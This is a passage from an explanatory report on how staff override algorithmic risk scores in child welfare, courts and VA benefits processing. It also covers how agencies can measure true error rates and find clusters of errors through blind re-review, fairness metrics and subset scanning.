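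The gap narrowed most, by 6 points, among reports with the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of this to the rule that staff need a supervisor's approval to leave such a report uninvestigated, which made these scores the hardest to override. Cheng and colleagues instead credit workers' disagreement with the tool for a smaller gap. Both can be right because Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with workers who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone.

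Error rates also fell in the before-and-after study. Reports that workers did not investigate but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 22% to 18% of reports for white children and from 25% to 20% for Black children. These figures make it less likely that the county narrowed the gap by neglecting children in danger.

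In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes can still be mistaken for the effect of a tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues controlled for the type of allegation and who reported it, among other things, and found no sign that the gap was already narrowing. However, their yearly results show that the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then widened again, although the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* concludes that the tool is reducing racial disparities. That is a fair reading of the before-and-after research, but there is good reason to keep measuring the gap because it widened after the first year.

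### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest recent field evidence comes from a large county in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether child protection teams of about five people could see a risk score for each family when deciding which reports to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Families who were reported again stayed in the same trial group. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted removal to foster care within two years. It summarised mainly past contact with child welfare and did not use the new allegation. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

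In a paper revised in February 2026, Grimon and Mills measured results with hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers controlled. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate is uncertain (*p* = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). For 11% of the children assigned to the score, it was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look it up, and these children's outcomes resembled those of the group without scores. This makes it more plausible that seeing the score caused the difference.

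Teams achieved this without following the score more closely. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. An analyst who tracked only how often teams agreed with the tool would have concluded that it had no effect.

Teams chose different children to investigate when the score was available, and the children they left uninvestigated had less subsequent harm. The difference was clearest among uninvestigated children with the highest score, 20, whose later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above average with it. Teams' decisions to disregard a high score had improved without becoming rarer, although there were few such children and the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07).

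Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. Teams' notes fit this explanation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings or custody in their notes, and more often used words that distinguish past from present events. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

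The trial had no group in which the tool alone decided which cases to investigate, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how the tool would have performed alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the score did better than this estimate when investigations were assumed to have realistic benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that people with the tool do better than people alone is considerably stronger than the evidence that they do better than the tool alone. The trial's estimates of racial effects are imprecise because the county is mostly white and only 170 Black children were in the trial.

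### Judges who override risk scores

Research on bail and sentencing, nearly all of it from before 2025, is less encouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that about 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while the other 10% did better. This may be why Grimon and Mills cite the study as evidence both of questionable overrides and that experts can correct some of an algorithm's biases. An average across all the judges would hide the few who did better than the algorithm.

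Kentucky judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Albright (2019) found that racial gaps in bail decisions grew after judges began receiving the scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the study, this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting decisions were more unequal than both the judges' earlier decisions and the recommendations, which is the opposite of what they found in Allegheny.

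Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges see a risk score at sentencing. The scores affected sentences, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who often have high scores because young people reoffend more.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on a defendant's release. Seeing the assessment made little difference to the decisions overall. Random assignment makes the design strong, but Grimon and Mills note that the trial involved only one judge. Angelova and colleagues found that judges differ so much that it would be unwise to generalise from a single judge's decisions.

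De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a Maryland study in which people miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Allegheny's call workers did roughly the reverse, correcting low scores better than high ones. Staff may catch one type of error well and the other poorly, so a single catch rate for both can be misleading.

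### Why some overrides help and others harm

Part of the difference comes from information that staff have and the tool lacks. Call workers hear the allegation, which the Colorado score deliberately left out. Grimon and Mills suggest that this division of labour helped, because workers knew what the tool had considered and where their own information was better. Judges also have information that a risk score lacks, such as a defendant's manner in court, but that information may not predict anything useful. Private information improves overrides only if it is relevant and staff weigh it correctly.

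It also matters whether staff override consistently. If one judge releases a low-risk defendant and another overrides the same rating, the outcome depends on who is on duty, and the differences can fall along racial lines, as in Kentucky. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less from one call worker to another after Allegheny introduced its tool. Deciding in teams may also make unusual decisions less likely. In one Colorado county, teams had to decide unanimously, and there were signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, although the county did not assign team size at random.

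The studies also disagree about what a good decision is. Leniency towards a high-risk nineteen-year-old is an error if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent reoffending, but a deliberate choice if youth reduces blame, as courts have long held. A child protection worker may decline to investigate a high-scoring family because an investigator visited last month and another visit would achieve little. The score measures the family's level of risk, but the worker's job includes considering how much an investigation would reduce it, so the decision shouldn't be counted as an error.

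But staff could defend any override by saying they were pursuing some other goal. An agency can prevent this by stating in advance which reasons justify an override, then checking whether staff apply them equally to different groups. The pattern Albright found would be hard to justify by any stated goal if judges overrode the same rating more often for Black defendants in otherwise similar cases.

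### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Green uses evidence about how people work with algorithms to argue against a common type of policy, which lets a government use an algorithm in important decisions if a person oversees it. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green uses "oversight" to mean real-time oversight of individual decisions, as when a judge considers a risk score.

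Green starts from the purpose of these policies, which rely on a person to catch the tool's errors and respond to individual circumstances. A human decision-maker may serve other purposes too, such as giving people someone to hear them out, but that would not justify using a tool with a high error rate, which is the situation that concerns Green.

He then claims that people cannot reliably do this job, and that the vast majority of research supports him. The bail studies mostly support his claim. Allegheny and Colorado are evidence that staff sometimes do the job well, and Grimon and Mills present their trial as proof that oversight can improve both outcomes and fairness. But staff can sometimes do the job well without doing it reliably. Even in Allegheny, with experienced workers and good access to records, 57% of the mistaken mandatory labels led to an investigation. The positive results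 also come from child protection offices with fairly favourable conditions, so they do not show that oversight would work in a hurried benefits office.

Green concludes from this that the policies give a false sense of security, because they make a faulty tool look acceptable. Weak oversight alone does not justify that conclusion, but it holds where an agency offers the mere presence of a person as proof of safety without measuring its catch rate. An agency that measured and published its catch rate would not be giving false assurance, even if the rate was poor.

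His related concern that blame shifts to frontline staff has some independent support. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years observing a child welfare agency and found that caseworkers, already pressed for time and resources, had to do extra work to repair problems that algorithms caused. They also cite research in which Allegheny's call workers were told little about how their tool worked and tried to learn more by playing a guessing game with colleagues.

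Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require evidence that human oversight of it works, a written case for the algorithm itself, and public review and approval. He doesn't propose removing the human and letting the algorithm decide. The Colorado trial provides something close to the evidence he asks for. But the best evidence about oversight comes from real use, which his procedure would not yet allow. One solution could be a limited trial, approved only to gather that evidence.

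### What to infer from a change in overrides

A change in the override rate is a reason to review individual cases, and the studies above suggest which ones. Suppose the benefits office from earlier sections sees overrides rise from 100 to 160 of its 2,000 monthly flags. Reviewers examine both months' overrides and find that 80 of the first 100 were right, and 90 of the later 160. Most were still right, but overrides that corrected a wrong flag rose by only 10, while those that went against a correct flag rose by 50. The office should find out what prompted the additional overrides before treating them as a sign of greater vigilance.

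If overrides fall, the office should check whether experienced staff have left. It should also examine flags that staff accepted, because errors they have stopped catching will not appear among the overrides.

The office should also run checks when the override rate is steady. In Colorado, decisions improved without a change in how closely teams followed the score, and they could also get worse without one. The office should compare what later happened to people whose recommendations staff accepted with what happened to those whose recommendations staff overrode, separately for flags and clearances and for each group of applicants. A fair comparison must account for the effects of the decisions themselves and for cases where nobody learns the truth.

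When an office discovers that a tool has been using wrong inputs, it can also test overrides with little extra work. It can recalculate the recommendations and check how often staff overrode the wrong ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. This requires a record of what staff saw, because faulty scores may be impossible to reproduce later, as the Allegheny researchers found. An office that doesn't want to wait for a fault could insert wrong recommendations into closed files and ask staff to decide the cases again. Staff may behave differently when their decisions won't affect a family, so the result would be a rough guide.

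These studies all concern scores or recommendations, and their results may not carry over to generative AI. When a tool drafts a summary of a claimant's file, there may be no recommendation to override. A caseworker who doesn't check the original file can correct a clumsy sentence and still miss that the summary left out a medical letter. Counting edits would therefore be a poor way to measure whether staff catch serious errors. The office would need to compare a sample of approved summaries with the files and count the serious errors that remain.

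## Measuring real error when most cases are never checked

An office cannot work out the share of wrong recommendations from its own case files, because most cases end with the first decision. An eligible applicant may accept a refusal because the letter is confusing or an appeal seems hopeless. An ineligible applicant who is paid has no reason to report the mistake.

### Selective labels

Sometimes officials learn the right answer only for cases they treated in a certain way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. If the defendant is jailed, the court has no outcome to compare with the tool's prediction.

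An analyst who uses released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with the same risk score would have behaved may underestimate the jailed defendants' risk. Judges see things that aren't in the data, such as a supportive family in the courtroom, and may have released the safer defendants on that basis.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, for courts that assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter one releases 80%. The analyst starts with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes those the tool rates as riskiest until 80% of that judge's original defendants remain. The analyst then compares how often the remaining people and those released by the stricter judge failed to return to court. The method cannot measure the tool's errors on defendants whom even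 the lenient judge jailed.

The benefits office would create the same problem if it investigated only flagged applications. If developers then retrained the tool on those results, the new data would contain no examples of the people the tool had missed.

### What the cheaper signals miss

An office has several signals of error that cost less than a fresh review. The table starts with the ones that miss most.

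| Signal | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Early warning of a new fault | People who don't know about the error or don't dare to complain |
| Number of appeals | Showing that more people dispute decisions | Whether the decisions were wrong |
| Overturn rate | Finding types of decision that often fail on appeal | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals, and nearly all wrong approvals |
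| Hit rate of investigations (the share that confirm a problem) | Estimating how often flags are right | Missed cases, if staff investigate only flags |
| Blind re-review of a random sample | Estimating the error rate for all cases of the sampled kind | Facts that never reached the file, and rare errors if the sample is small |

Appeals data need particular caution because people can use them to overstate or understate the error rate. Suppose staff at the benefits office accept 1,900 of the 2,000 flags and refuse those applicants, and that 220 of the refusals are wrong, a true error rate of 11.6%. If 10% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 2% of the others do, the office will receive about 22 + 34 = 56 appeals. Even if the appeal officer decides every one correctly, the overturn rate will be 22/56, or 39%. A critic could present this as the error rate, while a manager could say that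 appeals reversed only 22 of 1,900 refusals, or 1.2%.

An overturn rate also depends on what an appeal allows. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets veterans who disagree with a decision either submit new evidence or request a higher-level review, in which a more senior official looks again at the same file. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) reports that in fiscal 2025, 48% of claims with new evidence succeeded at least in part, compared with 24% of higher-level reviews. Many of the claims with new evidence succeed because the veteran has since found better evidence. Hennings, a former veterans' appeals judge whose law firm represents claimants, does not conclude that about half of the original decisions were wrong.

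The people who choose each route also differ. VA's appeals board denied 13% of appeals on its hearing track and 24% on its direct review track, and Hennings thinks the gap is mainly because veterans with stronger cases ask for hearings.

### How blind re-review works

In a blind re-review, reviewers decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. Suppose the benefits office draws 400 of the month's 2,000 flags at random and reviewers find that 60 are wrong. The estimated share of wrong flags is 60/400 = 15%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

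15% ± 3.5 points = 11.5% to 18.5%

Applied to all 2,000 flags, this means roughly 300 wrong ones, with a plausible range of 230 to 370. (The interval is slightly too wide, because the sample covers a fifth of all the flags.)

To find the catch rate, the office also needs to know how many overrides were right. The sample will contain only about 20 of the month's 100 overrides, so it makes sense to re-review all 100. If 80 were right, staff caught 80 of about 300 wrong flags, a catch rate of 27%. Because the 300 is an estimate, the catch rate could be from about 22% to 35%. The other 20 overrides reversed correct flags, so the false-override rate is 20/1,700, or 1.2%.

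Reviewing only the overrides does not show how many of a system's errors staff miss. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, examined 244 cases in which staff had overridden fixed-rule warnings and calculations in the software that rates disabilities. Its *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff made 50,800 such overrides in six months, of which about 5,200 were unwarranted. The remaining overrides, roughly 90%, were correct, although 4,700 of them lacked a valid justification. But the auditors did not sample warnings that staff had obeyed, so the share of wrong warnings that staff caught remains unknown.

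Reviewers can estimate how many ineligible applicants the tool misses by checking a sample of the cases it cleared. Suppose they examine 400 of the benefits office's 8,000 clearances and find that 8 applicants, or 2%, were ineligible. That suggests the tool missed about 160 people in total. Because the sample contains so few errors, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 1% to 4%, or 80 to 320 people. The office can now estimate two rates that it couldn't calculate from flags alone. The tool flagged about 91% of the estimated 1,860 ineligible applicants (1,700 flagged and 160 missed), and it wrongly flagged 300 of an estimated 8,140 eligible applicants, or 3.7%.

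A system may still be making errors even if a sample contains none. If reviewers found no mistakes in 400 clearances, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, which would be 60 missed cases a month.

### Why reviewers must be blind, and competent

A reviewer who knows that the tool flagged an application and a colleague refused it may look for reasons to agree, just as an officer can anchor on a risk score. This would make both the tool and the staff look more accurate than they are. The office should remove the recommendation, the decision and any appeal result from the file before review. It should also mix flagged and cleared files, because a reviewer who receives only flagged ones will know what the tool recommended.

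Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when the system's errors are rare. Suppose reviewers judge 5% of eligible people to be ineligible, and 5% of ineligible people to be eligible. If 2% of the people cleared are actually ineligible, reviewers will report 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%, more than three times the true share. A second blind review of every apparent error, and of some apparently correct cases, would help the office estimate how reliable its reviewers are.

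In VA's first trial of automated evidence gathering, internal reviewers missed errors that outside auditors later found. From December 2021, software pulled blood pressure readings and prescriptions from treatment records and listed them on a summary sheet for the staff member deciding the claim. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found missing and inaccurate readings. VA's own reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that the auditors found deficient, and a contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. A VA leader acknowledged that the internal reviewers may have been the wrong people for the job because they were experts in claims, not automation. The reviewers needed to build their own list of readings from the records and then compare it with the summary sheet. Hiding the tool's output would not have helped, since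 the summary sheet was what they were reviewing.

The auditors also found that 16 of 60 decisions, or 27%, were inaccurate. VA's ordinary quality checks had covered only three of the trial's 183 decisions and found no errors. With an error rate of 27%, three randomly chosen decisions would all be correct about 39% of the time, so finding no errors was weak evidence that the decisions were accurate. The main cause of the wrong decisions was guidance to staff that differed from VA's manual. A re-review measures the error rate of the whole process, and further work is needed to determine how many of the errors come from the software.

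Even a competent blind reviewer can judge only what is in the file. If nobody requested a medical record that would have proved a claim, the refusal may look correct. For part of the sample, reviewers should therefore contact applicants and look for missing evidence. They should also record separately whether the decision was right on the evidence available at the time and whether the person was in fact eligible.

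### Survivor benefits: faulty letters and wrong payments

VA pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. Since May 2020, an automated system has processed and granted some claims for this benefit without human involvement. Software extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms, then applies fixed rules that officials wrote. If the rules do not allow a grant, the claim goes to staff.

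VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that the system granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. The auditors examined 160 of them. In every one, the written decision failed to list the evidence properly, and 145 of the letters left out "favorable findings", facts VA had accepted in the survivor's favour. Only nine had an error that affected the payment. The published estimates therefore differ widely, with a legal or procedural fault in at least 8,000 decisions or letters and a wrong payment in at least 2% of decisions.

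The auditors published minimums of 189 wrong decisions and $2.7 million because their sample contained only nine errors. Their central estimate was 418 wrong payments, or about 5% of decisions, worth $6.7 million. That estimate corrects for the large share of high blood pressure claims in the sample. Such claims were half the sample, because early tests had suggested they contained more mistakes, but only about an eighth of the total. VA complained that the auditors had not shown that blood pressure claims were more prone to error, and VA OIG replied that it had never concluded that they were. The central estimate is consistent with five errors among the 80 blood pressure claims and four among the other 80, a difference that could easily be chance.

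Some journalists confused faulty paperwork with wrong outcomes. The evidence supported most of the grants, but the headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) suggests that almost everyone was wrongly treated. The $2.7 million total includes underpayments, for instance to surviving spouses who should have received extra money for a caregiver, but both that story and Nieberg's *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (2026) describe it as overpayments.

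Nieberg adds that the investigators found no wrong denials, but they could not have found any, because all 160 cases were grants and the system cannot refuse a claim. It can, however, pass a valid claim to staff instead of granting it, and staff may then delay or refuse it. Finding those cases would require sampling the claims passed to staff, much as US food-assistance quality control samples refusals as well as payments.

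The faulty letters still matter because favorable findings bind later decision-makers, so a survivor who knows about them has a stronger position in any future dispute. A survivor who cannot see what evidence VA used, or when VA received it, is also less likely to notice that payments started from the wrong date. Poor letters can therefore reduce appeals and hide the more serious errors. VA denies that the letters broke the law, arguing that no rule specifies where favorable findings must appear, although its staff had agreed with the auditors' findings in 2025.

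In April 2020, an analyst warned VA that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, but the responsible office closed the report that month without changing anything. Later quality checks focused on whether the system had extracted data correctly and followed its rules, and did not cover everything the law required in letters. VA defends using a separate checklist for automated claims by arguing that the manual one looks for variation between people, which a fixed-rule system does not have. This argument has some merit, because one test of a rule covers every case that meets its conditions, but the test must include the letter. The auditors checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. In July 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation to improve the checklist but left open the one to fix the automated process.

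The auditors did not take a matching sample of manual decisions, so it is unclear whether staff would have done better than the system. Another inspector general's review, covered in American Legion Department of California's *One Third of Veteran Disability Reduction Cases Had Errors*, found that claims processors elsewhere in VA made at least one error in about 34% of cases that could reduce a veteran's benefits. That figure also includes incomplete notices, so it is not comparable to the 5% figure for wrong payments.

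### Automated Decision Support: a fivefold rise in errors

The evidence is harder to interpret for Automated Decision Support, the much larger tool that grew out of the blood pressure trial. It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary for the person who decides the claim. It also checks whether there is enough evidence, and orders a medical exam if there isn't. The tool combines text extraction with fixed rules, and does not set the amount of compensation.

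VA is legally required to make a reasonable effort to gather the evidence a veteran needs. Failing to do so, for example by not requesting a necessary exam, is a "duty-to-assist error". The investigation *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA counted more than 66,000 of these errors in fiscal 2021, just before the tool's launch, and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. VA responded that there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors, and attributed the increase to a fourfold rise in appealed denials since 2020.

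VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so the count depends on how many do.

| | Fiscal 2021 | Latest figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-to-assist errors | 66,000 | 329,000 (2026) | 5.0 times |
| Higher-level reviews | 115,835 | 283,975 (2025) | 2.5 times |
| Share of reviews sent back for more evidence | 23% | 35% (2026) | 1.5 times |

The review counts come from Hennings and the other figures from KSL. VA is partly right, because more reviews would produce more recorded errors even if the quality of its work had not changed. But additional reviews alone could explain a fivefold rise only if there were about 580,000 reviews in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. More reviews also would not by themselves explain why officials sent back a larger share of them.

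Dividing the 329,000 errors by all claims would not give a true error rate, because nobody checked most claims for this kind of error. VA processed 2,517,519 claims in fiscal 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025), and handled 217,781 higher-level reviews, or about nine for every 100 claims. Dividing the errors by reviews would not give the share of reviews with a mistake either. In 2021, 23% of 115,835 reviews would have been about 27,000, far fewer than the 66,000 errors, so VA must count several errors in some cases or include errors found elsewhere, such as at its appeals board.

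A rough calculation suggests the tool is not the only cause. By April 2026 it was handling about 50,000 claims a month, or 600,000 a year, which is 24% of the fiscal 2024 total. Suppose veterans appealed these claims as often as others, and reviewers still sent back 23% of the claims prepared without the tool. To bring the average up to 35%, reviewers would have had to send back about 73% of the tool's claims (0.76 × 23% + 0.24 × 73% = 35%). That seems implausibly high, although veterans may well appeal the tool's claims more often.

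Other things changed over the same period. A 2022 law, the PACT Act, led to a large number of claims about toxic exposure. VA has lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to a member of Congress in FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, connects errors with pressure to decide claims quickly. Hennings thinks reviewers have also become more willing to disagree with the original decision. The share of higher-level reviews that succeeded rose from 14.5% in fiscal 2019 to 17.9% in 2021, before the tool existed.

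Even so, VA's claim that there is "no evidence" against the tool goes too far. Its inspector general found missing and inaccurate readings in the trial version. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses important details. In a 2025 case that KSL describes, the appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the records of a veteran whose asthma claim VA had refused without providing an exam. These reports make it likely that the tool contributes to some errors, but they cannot show how many.

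VA also cites its own accuracy rate, which was close to 94% in April 2026, against a target of 96%. The rate comes from a sample of both approvals and denials, so it is a better guide to overall quality than appeals are. However, it scores each medical condition separately. If a claim covers five conditions and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.94⁵, or about 73%. The rate is also a single average for all claims, so it cannot show whether claims prepared by the tool are better or worse than the rest.

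VA could compare the two methods by randomly assigning new claims that qualify for the tool to automated or manual preparation, with the same staff deciding both. Reviewers who don't know which method VA used would then check a random sample from each group for missing evidence, whether or not the veteran had appealed. If the true error rates were 10% and 13%, about 1,800 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 3,600 claims would equal about 7% of the tool's monthly volume.

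If VA were unwilling to randomise, it could estimate the tool's effect on errors from its gradual spread to new medical conditions. Suppose the error rate rose by 12 percentage points for conditions that had just moved to the tool, and by 10 points over the same months for conditions whose claims were still prepared by hand. The tool would be responsible for about 2 points of the rise, provided both sets of conditions would otherwise have followed the same trend. VA would need to record how it prepared each claim and use the same random checks for both sets. Its published error counts do not separate automated mistakes from human ones.

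## Methods for finding clusters of errors

An error cluster is a group of cases that share a case type, place or personal trait and have a higher error rate than other cases, by more than chance explains. Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 2,000 monthly flags concern self-employed applicants, whose irregular income the tool often misreads. Of those 200 flags, 90 (45%) are wrong, compared with 210 (11.7%) of the 1,800 flags on other applicants. The overall error rate is 15% (300 of 2,000), and a manager who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that almost half the flags on self-employed applicants are wrong.

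### Flagged more often, or wrongly more often?

A common check compares how often a tool selects people from each group. It would miss this cluster because the tool flags the same share of each group. If 1,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants are self-employed, it flags 20% of both the self-employed and everyone else.

The same check can also suggest a problem where eligible people face no extra risk. Take two towns with 1,000 applicants each:

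| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Applicants flagged | 305 | 135 |
| Eligible applicants flagged | 35 of 700 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 11.5% | 33.3% |

The tool flags people more than twice as often in Town A as in the other town, but only because more people in Town A are ineligible. It wrongly flags 5% of eligible people in each town.

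The reverse can happen too. In the next pair, the tool flags equally many people and has the same overall accuracy, but eligible people in Town D are almost three times as likely to receive a wrong flag:

| | Town C | Town D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Eligible applicants flagged | 20 of 760 (2.6%) | 60 of 840 (7.1%) |
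| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 30% |

Researchers have names for several of these comparisons. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses "demographic parity" for the gap in the share of people flagged. It uses "equalized odds" for the larger of two gaps, one in the share of eligible people flagged and the other in the share of ineligible people flagged. Towns A and B have a demographic parity gap of 17 percentage points and no equalized odds gap. Towns C and D have no demographic parity gap but an equalized odds gap of 12.5 points, because the tool flags 75% of ineligible people in one town and 87.5% in the other.

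Neither measure covers the bottom row of the tables, the share of flags that are wrong, and on that measure Town B does much worse than Town A. This conflict is hard to avoid. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are ineligible, *t* the share of ineligible people flagged and *e* the share of eligible people flagged. Then

share of flags that are wrong = *e*(1 − *p*) / [*e*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

If *e* and *t* are the same in two towns, a larger share of flags will be wrong in the town with fewer ineligible people, unless the tool makes no wrong flags. An office therefore has to choose a measure before it looks for clusters. The share of flags that are wrong helps it decide which flags staff should double-check, while the share of eligible people flagged is closer to what matters to an honest applicant. Both measures are higher for self-employed applicants than for others. The tool wrongly flags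 about 10% of eligible self-employed applicants and 3% of other eligible applicants.

A gap between groups can also close because the tool has become worse for everyone. Tomar tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize error rates between them (equalized odds). On average, it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both across the population and in the worst-off group. An office that tracks gaps should also record each group's error rate.

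### How many cases each group needs

A blind re-review of 400 randomly chosen flags would include about 40 from self-employed applicants, and reviewers would find about 18 of those wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate in this group would run from roughly 30% to 60%, which is imprecise but far enough above 11.7% for the office to notice.

Speakers of a minority language might account for only 20 flags a month, and the sample would include about four of these. Even if 45% of the group's flags are wrong, reviewers have a 39% chance of finding no more than one error among the four. Finding two errors wouldn't prove that the group's error rate is unusually high, because a group with the ordinary rate would produce two or more about 7% of the time.

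The office can fix this by oversampling, which means reviewing more cases from a small group than its share of flags would justify. Reviewing all 20 flags takes only 16 extra reviews a month. The analyst then has to weight the results before calculating an overall average. Suppose reviewers find 45 errors in 100 self-employed flags and 35 errors in 300 others. The raw error rate is 20%, but weighting each group by its real share of flags gives 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 11.7%, or 15%.

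Pooling several months of cases also helps. Six months of complete review would yield 120 cases from the language group, enough to estimate an error rate of 45% to within about 9 points. But pooling delays the result and may combine cases from different versions of the tool. If an update in May caused the errors, a pooled rate that includes earlier months will understate the error rate since the update.

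Tomar leaves groups with fewer than 25 cases out of comparisons so nobody treats their error rates as stable. The language group would reach 25 cases in two months if every case were reviewed, but would take about seven months with the ordinary sample. An office that sets such a minimum should publish a list of the groups that fell below it. Otherwise readers may assume the office checked those groups and found no problems.

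### Overrides as a cheap first signal

Before paying for extra reviews, the office can split its override rate by case type, using all 2,000 flags instead of a sample. If staff override 30 of the 200 self-employed flags (15%) and 70 of the other 1,800 (3.9%), the office has good reason to oversample self-employed cases next month. Tempest-Walters proposes a more elaborate version, in which an institution records the task type and risk level with each override and looks for combinations that often go wrong. This proposal is a research plan and has no results on outcomes yet.

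A high override rate for one case type suggests a cluster of errors but doesn't prove there is one. Reviews still need to include groups with low override rates. If caseworkers misread self-employed people's accounts in the same way as the tool, they will accept its incorrect flags, and the worst cluster in the office may have the lowest override rate.

### Planned breakdowns and false alarms

Once reviewers have supplied the right answers, the simplest method is to list the groups of interest in advance and compare each group's error rate with everyone else's. The more groups an office tests, the more false alarms it can expect. Suppose 20 groups all have the same true error rate, and the office tests each at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

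The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups is tested at 0.25%. The self-employed group still easily triggers an alarm, because the difference between error rates of 18 in 40 and 42 in 360 is 5.6 standard errors. Smaller clusters may be missed, because the correction raises the gap needed for an alarm from about 12 percentage points to 18 for a group of 40 in this sample. An agency can reduce this risk by taking a group that falls just short and testing it alone on next month's cases, with no correction for the other 19 groups.

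Checking one trait at a time can hide a cluster completely. Imagine 400 reviewed flags, 100 for each combination of sex and first language:

| Wrong flags per 100 | Majority language | Minority language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Women | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The error rate is 15% for each sex and for each language, but 25% for two of the four combinations of sex and language. Kearns and colleagues (2018) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering".

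Error rates are also noisier for smaller groups, so an office should be slow to announce which group has the highest rate. In Tomar's experiments on US census survey data, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58% of baseline comparisons between runs that differed only in their random seed. The seed also changed which data were sampled. An office could make a similar check by randomly splitting a month's reviews in half. If the two halves have different worst groups, the ranking is mostly noise.

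### Subset scanning

Planned breakdowns cover only the groups that somebody thought to list, and the number of possible groups is very large. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) allows a group to include any set of values for each trait, such as people who live in either of two districts and are under 25 or over 60. A trait with five values has 31 possible sets, so four such traits give 31⁴, or about 920,000 groups.

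Their subset scan searches for the group whose outcomes differ most from the tool's predictions. It needs each case's predicted probability *pᵢ* and actual outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scan works in three steps.

1. It scores a group by supposing that the true odds there are *q* times the predicted odds, and finding the *q* that fits best. The score is the maximum over *q* of ln(*q*) Σ*yᵢ* − Σ ln(1 − *pᵢ* + *qpᵢ*), where the sums run over the cases in the group.
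2. It takes one trait, holds the others fixed and finds the set of values with the highest score. A mathematical property of the score makes it possible to rank the values first, which avoids checking all 31 sets.
3. It moves to another trait and repeats, until the score stops rising. The result may fall slightly short of the best possible group, but the search is fast.

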